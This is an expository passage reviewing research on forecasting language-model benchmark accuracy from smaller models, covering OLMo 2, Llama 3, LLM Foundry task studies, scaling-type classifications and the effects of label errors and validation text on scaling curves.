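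The two models' climbs are closer in compute than in steps. The 7B model had used about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs by its climb and the 13B about 1.3 × 10²². The older OLMo-7B-0424 had used roughly 1.7 × 10²² when it left chance on lettered MMLU, at about 400 billion tokens. Three models are too few to establish a threshold, but the largest of the small models used only 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about a sixth of the 7B model's figure, so the small models couldn't have shown the climb or the steady phase after it.

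The three phases also mean that accuracy doesn't follow the usual sigmoid as a function of loss. Bhagia and colleagues therefore fitted the sigmoid only to the steady phase, using checkpoints of the target models themselves, and tried this only on MMLU. For the 7B model they used steps 170,000 to 450,000 of 928,000, and for the 13B model steps 50,000 to 150,000 of 596,000. Each model needed its own curve, because the two had different accuracies on the lettered format at the same task loss. With ranked classification, one curve had worked for all the models.

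The chained forecasts, which still took the loss from the small models, missed lettered MMLU by 0.3 points on the 7B model and 0.4 on the 13B. These errors are about as small as those for ranked MMLU, but the forecasts are much less impressive because the 7B model's curve extrapolates only from about halfway through its training, and the 13B's from about a quarter of the way through. Half of the 7B run takes about fifteen times as much compute as training all sixteen small models. A forecast made at that point can help a developer decide whether to finish a run, but not whether to start one.

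The 7B forecast also benefited from two errors that mostly cancelled. Given the model's actual loss, the curve from loss to accuracy had a relative error of 3.0%. That would be 0.75 points even at chance accuracy (25%), and the model scored well above chance, so the error in the predicted loss must have offset most of the curve's error.

### A larger target, and less compute for the fit

Bhagia and colleagues also used the same sixteen small models to forecast accuracy for OLMo 2 32B, which trained on 6 trillion tokens with 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, an extrapolation distance of nearly 600. Errors were higher overall, but the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were still within 3 points. The ARC benchmarks again had larger errors. MMLU had the closest forecast at both smaller scales, but Bhagia and colleagues don't mention it among their examples of benchmarks within 3 points.

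Forecasting a larger model changed the ranking less than using another loss did, as expected, because all three forecasts use the same fitted curves. Bhagia and colleagues take the result as a sign that the small models can reliably estimate the performance of much larger ones. The result supports this for the three benchmarks they name, but it also shows that the failure on ARC persists.

Cutting the compute for the fit had a larger effect. When the small models together used only 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, the relative error on MMLU was about 12%, or roughly 6 points, compared with 0.6 points with the full set. Each small model then used at most a thousandth of the target's compute, so the extrapolation distance was at least 1,000. MMLU no longer looks easy to forecast with so little compute, since its error is larger than the 9.4% for ARC-Easy with the full set.

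Bhagia and colleagues' errors varied erratically on the two ARC benchmarks, with slight improvements when they used less compute. Heineman and colleagues found a similarly odd pattern in their partial repeat, which made forecasts for the 13B model both from small models up to about 1 billion parameters and from a set that included models up to 3.2 billion.

| Benchmark | 13B relative error, small models up to about 1B | 13B relative error, small models up to 3.2B |
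|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| PIQA | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| OpenBookQA | 7.7% | 6.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7% | 13.0% |
| Average | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The larger models reduced the error on four benchmarks and increased it on the other four, and the average barely changed. The original forecasts for this target had an average relative error of about 6%, so most of the improvement in the repeat probably came from other details of the fit and scoring rather than from the shorter extrapolation. More compute helps when the formula has the right shape but the small models are too far from the target to fit it accurately, as seems to be the case on MMLU. If the shape is wrong, as it may be on ARC-Challenge, better data won't necessarily improve the forecast.

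### Meta's forecast of ARC-Challenge

Meta published a successful two-stage forecast of ARC-Challenge five months before the OLMo 2 study. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the forecast for Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. In the first stage, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOPs, found the best model size for each budget, and fitted a linear relation between compute and the loss on the correct answers. The extrapolation distance from the largest of these budgets to Llama 3 405B is 3,800, or about 3.6 orders of magnitude, which the paper describes as four.

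The paper gives no numerical error. It reports only that the forecast "slightly underestimates" the final performance, on a single benchmark. Even so, a slight underestimate is a much smaller error than those of the OLMo 2 forecasts, which missed the same benchmark by more than 10 points at distances of 80 and 200.

Several differences could explain this. Meta fitted its sigmoid to the older Llama 2 models as well as the small ones, and the largest Llama 2 used about a fiftieth of the target's compute. The upper part of the curve was therefore fitted to real scores, although Llama 2 was trained on different text and split it into tokens differently. Meta also predicted the loss from compute alone, which improved the loss forecast for ARC-Challenge in the OLMo 2 study. The target's accuracy was probably close to the ceiling as well, since the fine-tuned version of Llama 3 405B scores 96.9%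 on ARC-Challenge. If the version that Meta forecast scored close to that, the sigmoid was almost flat there, and even a poor loss forecast would have changed the predicted accuracy very little.

### Picking the loss after seeing the score

Using whichever of the three losses works best on each benchmark (C4 loss for ARC, task loss for MMLU, task cross-entropy for Social IQa) gives an average error of 1.0 point on the 7B model, half that of the best single loss. This isn't a forecast, because the choice of loss depends on the scores it is supposed to predict. Trying several losses also makes it more likely that one will be accurate by chance. If a poor method's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of landing within 1 point of the truth is 16% with one attempt and about 40% with the best of three independent attempts.

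The 13B model allows a fairer test. Choosing the best loss for each benchmark on the 7B model and keeping those choices for the 13B gives an average error of 2.0 points. That is twice the error on the 7B, but well below the 3.5 points from C4 loss, the best single loss for the 13B. Most choices still worked well, including C4 loss for both ARC benchmarks. The main exception was OpenBookQA, where C4 loss predicted the 7B model's accuracy very closely but missed the 13B model's by 5.1 points.

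A developer who already has a finished 7B model could legitimately forecast the 13B model this way. The test is still mild, because the two target models are close in scale. The developer could also add the 7B model to the fit.

Patel and colleagues chose among 80 measures without looking at the target. Each measure tracks how closely a model's predictions follow a worked solution by a stronger model, such as how often the solution's next token is among the model's top five guesses. For each benchmark, they fitted every measure on the first half of the early checkpoints, picked the one that extrapolated best to the second half, and then tested it on the final checkpoint. The table compares the chosen measure's absolute errors on OLMo 3 7B, in points, with those of validation loss and of a direct curve from training steps. These are apparently errors of the curve alone, since Patel and colleagues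 describe no separate forecast of the final loss for this test.

| Benchmark | Measure chosen beforehand | Validation loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
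| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The measure chosen beforehand has less than half the average error of the alternatives, though it is best on only five of the ten benchmarks. Picking the best measure for each benchmark in hindsight would lower the average error from 2.4 points to 1.1, making the forecasts look more accurate than they are.

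Patel and colleagues measured the same effect more directly in another experiment, in which they tried to predict the ranking of 18 finished models on six reasoning benchmarks. The best single measure, chosen using all the scores, had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the true order. When they could choose the measure using only other benchmarks, the correlation was 0.54.

The sixteen OLMo 2 small models would allow a similar check. A forecaster could use each loss to predict the results of the 1.3-billion-parameter models from the three smaller sizes, then choose one loss per benchmark before training the target model. This would probably reveal a loss that is too sensitive, like task cross-entropy on MMLU. It might not reveal the ARC failure, because the task-loss formula fitted all sixteen models closely and was wrong only when extrapolated beyond them.

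## Forty-six tasks in one set of models: a predictable average and 18 predictable tasks

The ten benchmarks in the OLMo 2 study are too few to show how common predictable benchmarks are. The best-known estimate comes from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, for which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on 46 tasks. They could forecast the average score closely, but not the scores on single tasks.

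They used three text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. On each, they trained models of four small sizes, up to 411 million parameters, with up to eight amounts of training data, from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Only nine of the 104 models are larger. The tasks come from LLM Foundry, a public test suite, and include most of the benchmarks discussed so far, law-school admission questions, simple arithmetic and 15 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that hundreds of researchers contributed to.

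### An exponential curve from loss to error

The first stage predicts validation loss on C4 from compute C and from M, the number of training tokens per parameter:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

This is the loss formula from the OLMo 2 forecasts, rewritten assuming that parameters and tokens have the same exponent, α. The exponent η is half of α because parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute when M is fixed. Training on more tokens per parameter changes the height of the loss curve but not η, the exponent at which the loss above E shrinks with compute.

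The second stage predicts the share of wrong answers, averaged over tasks:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate that a very poor model approaches, and k and γ set how quickly the error falls as the loss improves. For the RedPajama models, Gadre and colleagues obtained ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715. A loss of 4 then gives an error rate of 73%, a loss of 3 gives 60%, and a loss of 2.5 gives 49%. The error falls faster as the loss decreases, as it does on the lower half of the S-shaped curve. Unlike the S-shaped curve, this one never flattens towards a perfect score. It ends where the loss reaches its minimum, E, which was 1.84 for RedPajama and corresponds to an error rate of about 26%.

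The curve becomes a straight line when plotted against exp(−γL) instead of L, which is what later authors mean by linear scaling.

### A close average and poor single tasks

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average over 17 of the 46 tasks. They kept a task if at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points or more. Five small models were enough for the loss formula, and they added a sixth, with 1.4 billion parameters, for the error curve.

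The main target model had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. Its compute was about 24 times that of the largest model in the fit, compared with 80 and 200 times for the OLMo 2 forecasts. The table gives the relative errors of the chained forecasts as percentages of the actual error rate, not of the accuracy as in the earlier sections. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

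| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

The fitted formulas predicted an average error rate between 46% and 48% for the target, so they were off by about 0.07, 0.02 and 1.4 percentage points. Predictions for single tasks were off by far more. If a model gets 30% of HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80% is 24 percentage points.

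The method's relative error can be much larger than the 0.05% for RedPajama. The error for that main target rose to 10.64% when Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit. For a second target, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama, the error was 3.6%.

Leaving that model out made the forecast of the average worse for all three text collections but improved eight of the twelve single-task forecasts. The HellaSwag error for RefinedWeb fell from 82.0% to 6.5%, while the OpenBookQA error for C4 rose from 16.8% to 96.2%. Changes this large suggest that the single-task curves were poorly determined. Each curve had three parameters fitted to only five or six points, so an unusual score from one small model could change the extrapolation substantially.

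### How opposite misses disappear in an average

Suppose a developer forecasts the error rates of four tasks:

| Invented task | Forecast error rate | Actual error rate | Miss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | +10 |
| B | 50% | 58% | −8 |
| C | 60% | 55% | +5 |
| D | 45% | 51% | −6 |
| Average | 48.75% | 48.5% | +0.25 |

The forecast for task C is off by exactly 5 points, the forecasts for the other tasks are off by more, and the typical miss is about 7. The forecast of the average is still almost perfect. Gadre and colleagues fitted their curve to the average itself, so in their case the ups and downs of single tasks partly cancelled before the fit.

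Errors cancel more reliably when the average covers more tasks. If each of 17 forecasts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 8/√17, or 1.9 points. Errors with a common cause don't cancel in this way. The OLMo 2 forecasts for the 7B model were mostly too low, so averaging the scores first would have reduced the miss only from 3.8 points to 2.7.

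Tasks whose scores hardly change also make the average easier to predict. A task that stays at chance adds the same amount to the forecast and to the actual average, but it gives no information about progress. The forecast of the average over all 46 tasks had a relative error below 3%, even though most of the models did little better than guessing on many of the tasks.

The average is useful for comparing training methods. Gadre and colleagues ranked their nine largest models by predicted average error on the 17 tasks, and the rank correlation with the actual order was 0.88. But a developer can't use the average to determine the score on a single task such as HellaSwag, and Gadre and colleagues left single-task forecasts to future work.

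### Six types of scaling

A year later, Lourie and colleagues used the same results to examine the tasks individually. They plotted accuracy against validation loss for each task and sorted the 46 plots into six types by eye. The definitions below are theirs, and the counts are based on the appendix figures. Robertson (2025) lists the tasks in those figures one by one in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*.

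| Type | What happens as the loss improves | Example | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Accuracy rises with little scatter around the trend | HellaSwag | 18 | 39% |
| Inverse | Accuracy falls | BIG-bench elementary maths | 4 | 9% |
| Nonmonotonic | Accuracy switches between rising and falling | ARC-Challenge | 6 | 13% |
| Noisy | Accuracy rises, with wide scatter | BoolQ | 7 | 15% |
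| Trendless | Accuracy is flat, or too scattered to show a trend | MathQA | 9 | 20% |
| Breakthrough | Accuracy is flat, rises abruptly and levels off | PubMed QA | 2 | 4% |

(MathQA is a set of maths word problems with answer options, and PubMed QA asks about medical research abstracts.)

The predictable group also includes ARC-Easy, PIQA, OpenBookQA, Winogrande and MMLU. LLM Foundry counts MMLU as two tasks, one with worked examples and one without. CommonsenseQA is nonmonotonic. The types don't match the OLMo 2 results in any simple way. MMLU and ARC-Easy are both predictable here, but of the two, only MMLU was easy to forecast from task loss in the OLMo 2 results.

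Lourie and colleagues fitted the exponential curve of Gadre and colleagues to each plot. With the limits they set on its three parameters, this curve can only rise or stay flat as the loss improves, so it can't describe an inverse or nonmonotonic task, even with more data of the same kind.

### What the 39% counts

The 39% is the share of tasks that are "predictable" in the first sense, a close fit to existing results, so it doesn't measure forecast error. Tasks that are predictable in this sense can still be forecast poorly. Gadre and colleagues made twelve forecasts for four of them, ARC-Easy, LAMBADA, OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, and only three of the forecasts had a relative error below 10%.

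A forecast can also be accurate when the plot shows no trend. If every model scores about 25% on a four-option task, a forecast of 25% for a slightly larger model will probably be nearly right. It will fail only when models start to learn the task, which can't be predicted from the flat scores.

Whether breakthrough tasks count as predictable depends on the definition. In the first version of the paper, Lourie and colleagues describe them as tasks that a sigmoid fits better, and a sigmoid is the usual second stage of a two-stage forecast. Including the two breakthrough tasks raises the predictable share to 20 of 46, or 43%. This is a fair count of the tasks that fit a standard curve, but a less fair count of those that could have been forecast, because models from before the rise don't show where it will begin or how high it will go. Lourie and colleagues exclude these tasks because they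 consider a sigmoid difficult to extrapolate.

Noisy tasks also improve with scale, and counting them with the predictable and breakthrough tasks gives 27 of 46, or 59%. One of these tasks, Social IQa, shouldn't count because LLM Foundry's version had wrong answer labels. Lourie and colleagues say they leave it out of their analysis, but the total of 46 appears to include it. Without it, the main figure would be 18 of 45, or 40%.

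The boundary between predictable and noisy tasks is harder to settle because the paper gives no numerical cut-off. Robertson tested how much the count depends on who judges the plots by giving the same plots to o3, an OpenAI model, with several descriptions of "predictable". A very strict description yielded 3 predictable tasks of the 46. Descriptions closer to the paper's wording yielded 23, 24 and 30 (50% to 65%), and the 24 and 30 came from two runs of the same prompt.

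This criticism weakens the precise figure more than the general finding. The model's classifications are also unreliable, since it gave 24 on one run and 30 on the next, and under the strict description it rejected HellaSwag but accepted two tasks that Lourie and colleagues call noisy. But it rejected all 13 inverse and trendless tasks under every description. Nearly all the disagreement is about tasks that improve in some way, where the classification depends on how much scatter is allowed. At least 28% of the tasks therefore look unpredictable under every classification, and the rest of the 61% is debatable.

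Robertson recommends a fixed rule, such as requiring an R² of at least 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the fitted curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. The published version of the paper, from November 2025, gives an R² for each task but still sorts the tasks informally. Lourie and colleagues argue that researchers who disagree about particular plots might also disagree about formal criteria. R² would also be a poor measure of fit on tasks where accuracy barely varies. If every model scores between 24% and 26%, there is almost no variation to account for, so R² can be near zero even though every score is within about a percentage point of the curve.

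### Small models and short tests

The 39% also depends on which tasks are included. Of the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues selected because small models beat chance on them, 11 (65%) are predictable. Of the other 29, only 7 (24%) are. Many tasks in the second group are too hard for models of this size. Ninety-five of the 104 models have at most 411 million parameters, and training the largest took only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a small fraction of the compute used to train the 7B OLMo 2 model. Krajewski and colleagues, who used models of up to 17 billion parameters, are more optimistic about forecasting accuracy.

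Answer format also makes a large difference. The model has to produce its own answer on 13 of the 46 tasks and chooses between options on the other 33.

| Answer format | Tasks | Predictable | Share predictable | Inverse, nonmonotonic or trendless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model produces the answer | 13 | 9 | 69% | 0 |
| Model chooses between options | 33 | 9 | 27% | 19 |

Guessing probably explains much of this. A weak model that must write its own answer scores close to zero and can only improve. On multiple-choice tasks it scores near chance, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses can move its score either way, which may look like a decline or a reversal.

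Short tests make the drift worse. Of the 15 tasks with fewer than 300 questions, four are predictable, compared with 14 of the 31 longer ones. WinoGender, which tests for gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, appears as two tasks of 60 questions each, and both are trendless. For a model that guesses between two options, the standard deviation of the score on such a task is 6.5 points, so a real improvement of 5 points would be hard to see. MMLU, by contrast, has 14,042 questions and a sampling error below half a point. Even a small rise can therefore form a clean curve, although Gadre and colleagues left MMLU out of their 17 tasks because their models scored close to chance.

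Sampling error can't explain every irregular task. BIG-bench elementary maths has 38,160 questions, so its sampling error is about 0.2 points, yet it shows inverse scaling. BBQ, a test of social bias with 58,492 questions, is nonmonotonic. On these tasks, models with a lower loss evidently do worse over part of the range.

Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice. They note that neural networks were once hard to train and became reliable as researchers learnt how to design and adjust them, and they expect that better techniques might make forecasts reliable too. Changing the training text or test software can already move a task from one type to another.

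Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) have since studied one possible improvement in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no regular curve was visible. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models need this much tuning because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

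Gadre and colleagues trained 435 models to find good settings, but spread them over many sizes and architectures, and didn't tune again for longer or shorter training. Poor tuning may therefore have distorted their first stage. It explains the 39% less convincingly, because those plots show accuracy against the loss each model reached. A badly tuned model has a higher loss and usually a lower accuracy, so its point moves mostly along the curve rather than away from it. Better tuning also can't help much on a task where every model of this size is guessing.

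### A trained predictor in place of the curve

If many tasks don't follow a simple curve, a forecaster could stop assuming one. The three researchers who did the 46-task reanalysis took this approach with two colleagues in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, first released in January 2026. They trained a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, to predict a language model's later accuracy on a task from its accuracy so far.

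The predictor takes as input the accuracies measured so far, the compute used between measurements, and the probabilities that the language model assigned to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. The usual method uses only the average loss on those tokens. The predictor outputs a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point in training. It was trained on 144 language model runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 text collections. Each run has an accuracy record for each of 66 tasks, for a total of 9,504 records.

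In the tests, the predictor was given the first 20% of a new training run and forecast the rest. Its average absolute error was 1.99 percentage points, 44% lower than the 3.56 points for a sigmoid fitted to each task. The sigmoid had the advantage of receiving the true validation loss at every later point, so its errors come only from the second stage, predicting accuracy from loss. The table shows absolute errors in percentage points. The second column shows the error from always predicting a task's average accuracy in the training data.

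| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Fitted sigmoid | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Social IQa | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.3 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| Winogrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

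The predictor beats the sigmoid on all ten benchmarks, but by very different amounts. On HellaSwag it removes almost 90% of the sigmoid's error. On BoolQ, where the sigmoid was barely better than predicting the average, the predictor is still off by more than 5 points. A more flexible method seems to help little if the scores fluctuate.

The 66 tasks are less varied than a reader might expect, because most are MMLU subjects. MMLU's 57 subjects and the table's nine other benchmarks add up to 66, and counting the MMLU row 57 times and each other row once reproduces both overall averages, 1.99 and 3.56. MMLU subjects therefore account for about 86% of the headline result. In another test, the predictor was not trained on 13 randomly chosen tasks but still forecast them better than sigmoids fitted to those tasks. A random sample of 13 would include about 11 MMLU subjects on average, so the predictor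 had probably trained on dozens of similar tasks.

The comparison doesn't show that the sigmoid's shape is the main problem either. The predictor uses the new model's scores so far, whereas the sigmoid is a single curve per task fitted to other models, so it can't adjust to a model that is unusually good or bad for its loss. A version of the predictor without loss information achieved about 90% of the improvement over the sigmoid, and adding the separate token probabilities supplied the other 10%. Replacing those probabilities with the average validation loss did no better than using the accuracy record alone.

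The accuracy record alone isn't enough, however. An older predictor, trained on learning curves in general, was also given the first 20% of each run and did about as well as the sigmoid. Training on real language models evidently matters, and the benefit seems to carry over to unfamiliar models. The tests included Pythia, an open family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with a different architecture. On these, the sigmoid's error was about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models, and the predictor trained on language models had its largest lead.

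When a benchmark is hard to forecast, the predictor's range of likely accuracies still shows a developer roughly how uncertain the forecast is. The range that should contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%. The predictor also picked the better of two training runs 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid. Both kinds of prediction require the first fifth of the run, so they can't help a developer decide whether to start it. The tests cover only tasks where the model chooses between options, not those where it has to write an answer.

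## The same task can scale cleanly in one study and not in another

The count of 18 predictable tasks out of 46 comes from one set of models and one version of each test. Lourie and colleagues also checked whether the trends recur in a second set of models on the ten tasks that both sets share, and found that the trend changed completely on some tasks.

The second set comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), an Allen Institute for AI study that tested whether small models can be used to predict which training text will produce the best larger model. The team trained 1,050 models on 25 text collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The seed determines a model's initial parameter values and the order of its training text. The full training length was 100 tokens per parameter.

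Lourie and colleagues used 200 checkpoints from this set, covering five sizes from 20 million to 1 billion parameters, five text collections and eight points in training. They measured each checkpoint's validation loss on C4 so they could plot both sets of models on the same axis.

### Ten shared tasks, two versions of each test

The two studies used different test software. Magnusson and colleagues followed the OLMES standard, with ranked classification and five worked examples for every task. Gadre and colleagues used LLM Foundry, which has its own copies of the questions, varies the number of examples, and changes the number of answer options on two of the ten tasks.

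| Benchmark | Type in the 46-task analysis | Worked examples in LLM Foundry | Options in LLM Foundry | Options in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Predictable | 5 or 0 | 4 | 4 |
| HellaSwag | Predictable | 10 or 0 | 4 | 4 |
| ARC-Easy | Predictable | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Nonmonotonic | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| PIQA | Predictable | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Social IQa | Noisy | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Nonmonotonic | 10 | 4 | 5 |
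| OpenBookQA | Predictable | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| BoolQ | Noisy | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Winogrande | Predictable | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Lourie and colleagues name CommonsenseQA, BoolQ and MMLU as tasks whose trends differ between the studies. They don't count how many of the ten tasks keep the same type of trend, so we can't tell from the comparison how often trends change.

CommonsenseQA changes the most between studies. In the results of Gadre and colleagues, its accuracy switches between rising and falling as the loss improves, while in the DataDecide results it follows a clean curve. The change probably isn't explained by the number of answer options alone, though that is the most visible difference. Removing one of five options raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25%. With 1,221 questions, the sampling error for a model that guesses is about 1.1 points with five options and 1.2 with four. Removing an option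 should therefore move the whole curve up and add almost no scatter.

Guessing doesn't fully explain it either, because CommonsenseQA is one of the 17 tasks on which small models clearly beat chance. The prompts, worked examples and model architectures also differ, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Scoring the same models with both versions of the test would show whether the software or the models are responsible.

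**BoolQ** looks trendless in the DataDecide results, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of validation loss among the models. The models of Gadre and colleagues cover a wider range, and there the upward trend is easier to see. The effect of the range is simple to calculate. If accuracy changes by s points per unit of loss, the models are spread evenly over a range of w units, and the scatter around the trend has a standard deviation of σ points, then

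R² = (s·w)²/12 ÷ [(s·w)²/12 + σ²]

Suppose the slope s is 10 and the scatter σ is 2. Models that span 2.5 units of loss give an R² of 0.93, which looks like a clear trend. Models that span 0.5 units give an R² of 0.34, although the task, slope and scatter are the same.

The DataDecide models may also be too weak for BoolQ. Magnusson and colleagues report that it is the only one of the ten tasks on which their models' performance is trivial. Their largest models used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly a tenth of the largest compute used in the other study. Lourie and colleagues left out the DataDecide models below 20 million parameters, but adding them would widen the range only at the weak end, where models are probably guessing. Stronger models would be more useful, though BoolQ might still be hard to forecast because its scores remain noisy over the wider range.

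MMLU scores rise as loss falls in both studies, but the shape of the curve and the amount of scatter differ greatly. Answer format may be part of the reason. Gadre and colleagues' models scored close to chance, while Magnusson and colleagues, who used ranked classification, got a usable signal from models with at most 1 billion parameters. A developer who knows only that MMLU "scales predictably" still doesn't know which curve to use.

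### A labelling error in Social IQa

LLM Foundry had incorrect answer labels for Social IQa until version 0.5.0. Gadre and colleagues ran at least some of their experiments with version 0.4.0.

A label is usually a number that identifies the right option, so a small programming mistake can make a whole test's scores wrong. One Social IQa question in *Standard LLM Evals*, a collection of benchmark questions, is about people who happily join Sydney for trick-or-treating. It asks what they will want to do next, and the options are "go home", "did this to get candy" and "get candy". The label is 2, which means the third option because the count starts from zero. Software that counted from one would mark the second option as correct and penalise every model that chose the right answer. This is only an illustration, and the fault in LLM Foundry may have been different.

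The effect on a scaling curve depends on how many labels are wrong. On a two-option test where a share f of the labels is wrong, regardless of how hard the questions are, a model with true accuracy p gets a measured accuracy of

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − 2f)

Suppose a small model has a true accuracy of 60% and a large one 80%:

| Share of labels wrong | Small model's measured accuracy | Large model's measured accuracy | Apparent trend |
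|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 80% | Clear improvement |
| 25% | 55% | 65% | Weaker improvement |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| 75% | 45% | 35% | Decline |

With the same two models, the larger can therefore appear better than the smaller, equal to it or worse. A researcher who saw only the scores might conclude that language models can't learn social reasoning at this scale, or that they lose it as they grow. It is worth reading some of the questions that strong models get "wrong" before calling a benchmark unpredictable.

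Social IQa can still be hard to predict even with the correct labels in the OLMES version. Magnusson and colleagues found that results from small models were a poor guide to which training text would give the best score at 1 billion parameters. The labelling error is a reason to discard the old result, but it isn't evidence that the benchmark scales cleanly.

The error probably had little effect on the main forecasts by Gadre and colleagues, because their rule for excluding tasks that were too hard also kept this broken one out of the 17-task average.

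### How the validation text can reverse a comparison

A trend can also change with the text used to measure validation loss, even when the models, the test and the scores stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, and measured their validation loss on two texts, C4 and code in 100 programming languages. They plotted accuracy on HellaSwag and on CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage.

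| Task | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both training texts give the same curve | C4 looks much better |
| CoQA | RedPajama looks better | C4 looks better |

"Better" here means a higher accuracy at the same loss. An invented example with four models shows how the CoQA result can reverse:

| Invented model | Training text | Loss on C4 | Loss on code | CoQA accuracy |
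|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-small | C4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 20% |
| C-large | C4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 30% |
| R-small | RedPajama | 3.2 | 2.0 | 26% |
| R-large | RedPajama | 2.8 | 1.6 | 36% |

The two small models both have a loss of 3.2 on C4, but the one trained on RedPajama is 6 points more accurate. The two large models both have a loss of 2.8 on C4, and the gap in accuracy is again 6 points. RedPajama therefore looks like the better training text.

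Measuring the loss on code instead leaves the accuracies unchanged, so each point on the plot can move only sideways. RedPajama includes program code, while the English filtering of C4 leaves very little. The RedPajama models are therefore better at predicting code, and their points move further towards low loss. R-small now has the same loss as C-large, 2.0, but its accuracy is 4 points lower, so C4 looks like the better training text.

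In each pair of models, accuracy rises by 10 points as the loss falls by 0.4, a slope of 25 points per unit of loss. A RedPajama model's code loss is 0.4 lower than that of a C4 model of the same size, so the new gap is 6 − 25 × 0.4 = −4 points.

Neither plot directly shows which text to train on. If the two small models cost the same to train, the developer should prefer R-small because it scores 26% and the other scores 20%, a comparison that doesn't require a validation loss. Gadre and colleagues also warn that using a single loss to compare models trained on different text can mislead, and recommend fitting a separate loss-to-accuracy curve for each training text.

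Code would also be a poor choice for the first stage of a forecast with C4-trained models. When Gadre and colleagues extrapolated these models' loss on programming languages, many errors were large. Their forecasts of loss on German text were much more accurate, with a relative error of at most 7.6%, although C4's English filter should have removed most German too.

### With the same training text, the link is more stable

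The reversal requires two training texts. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined what happens when the training text stays the same and other things change. They used over 6,000 checkpoints and fitted curves of the form

L_task = K·(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

L_val is the validation loss, L_task is the task loss, and E_val and E_task are the lowest values they can reach. K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) usually had a small effect, and changing the model size, context length (how much text the model reads at once) or optimiser settings had almost none.

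The table shows some of their models with about 420 million parameters, after roughly 8 billion training tokens. Llama and Mamba are very different architectures. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of sources, used here with copyrighted material removed. The losses appear to be per token, so they aren't comparable with losses in bits per byte.

| Architecture | Training text | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | HellaSwag loss | PIQA loss | ARC-Easy loss | MMLU loss |
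|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.01 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 2.14 |
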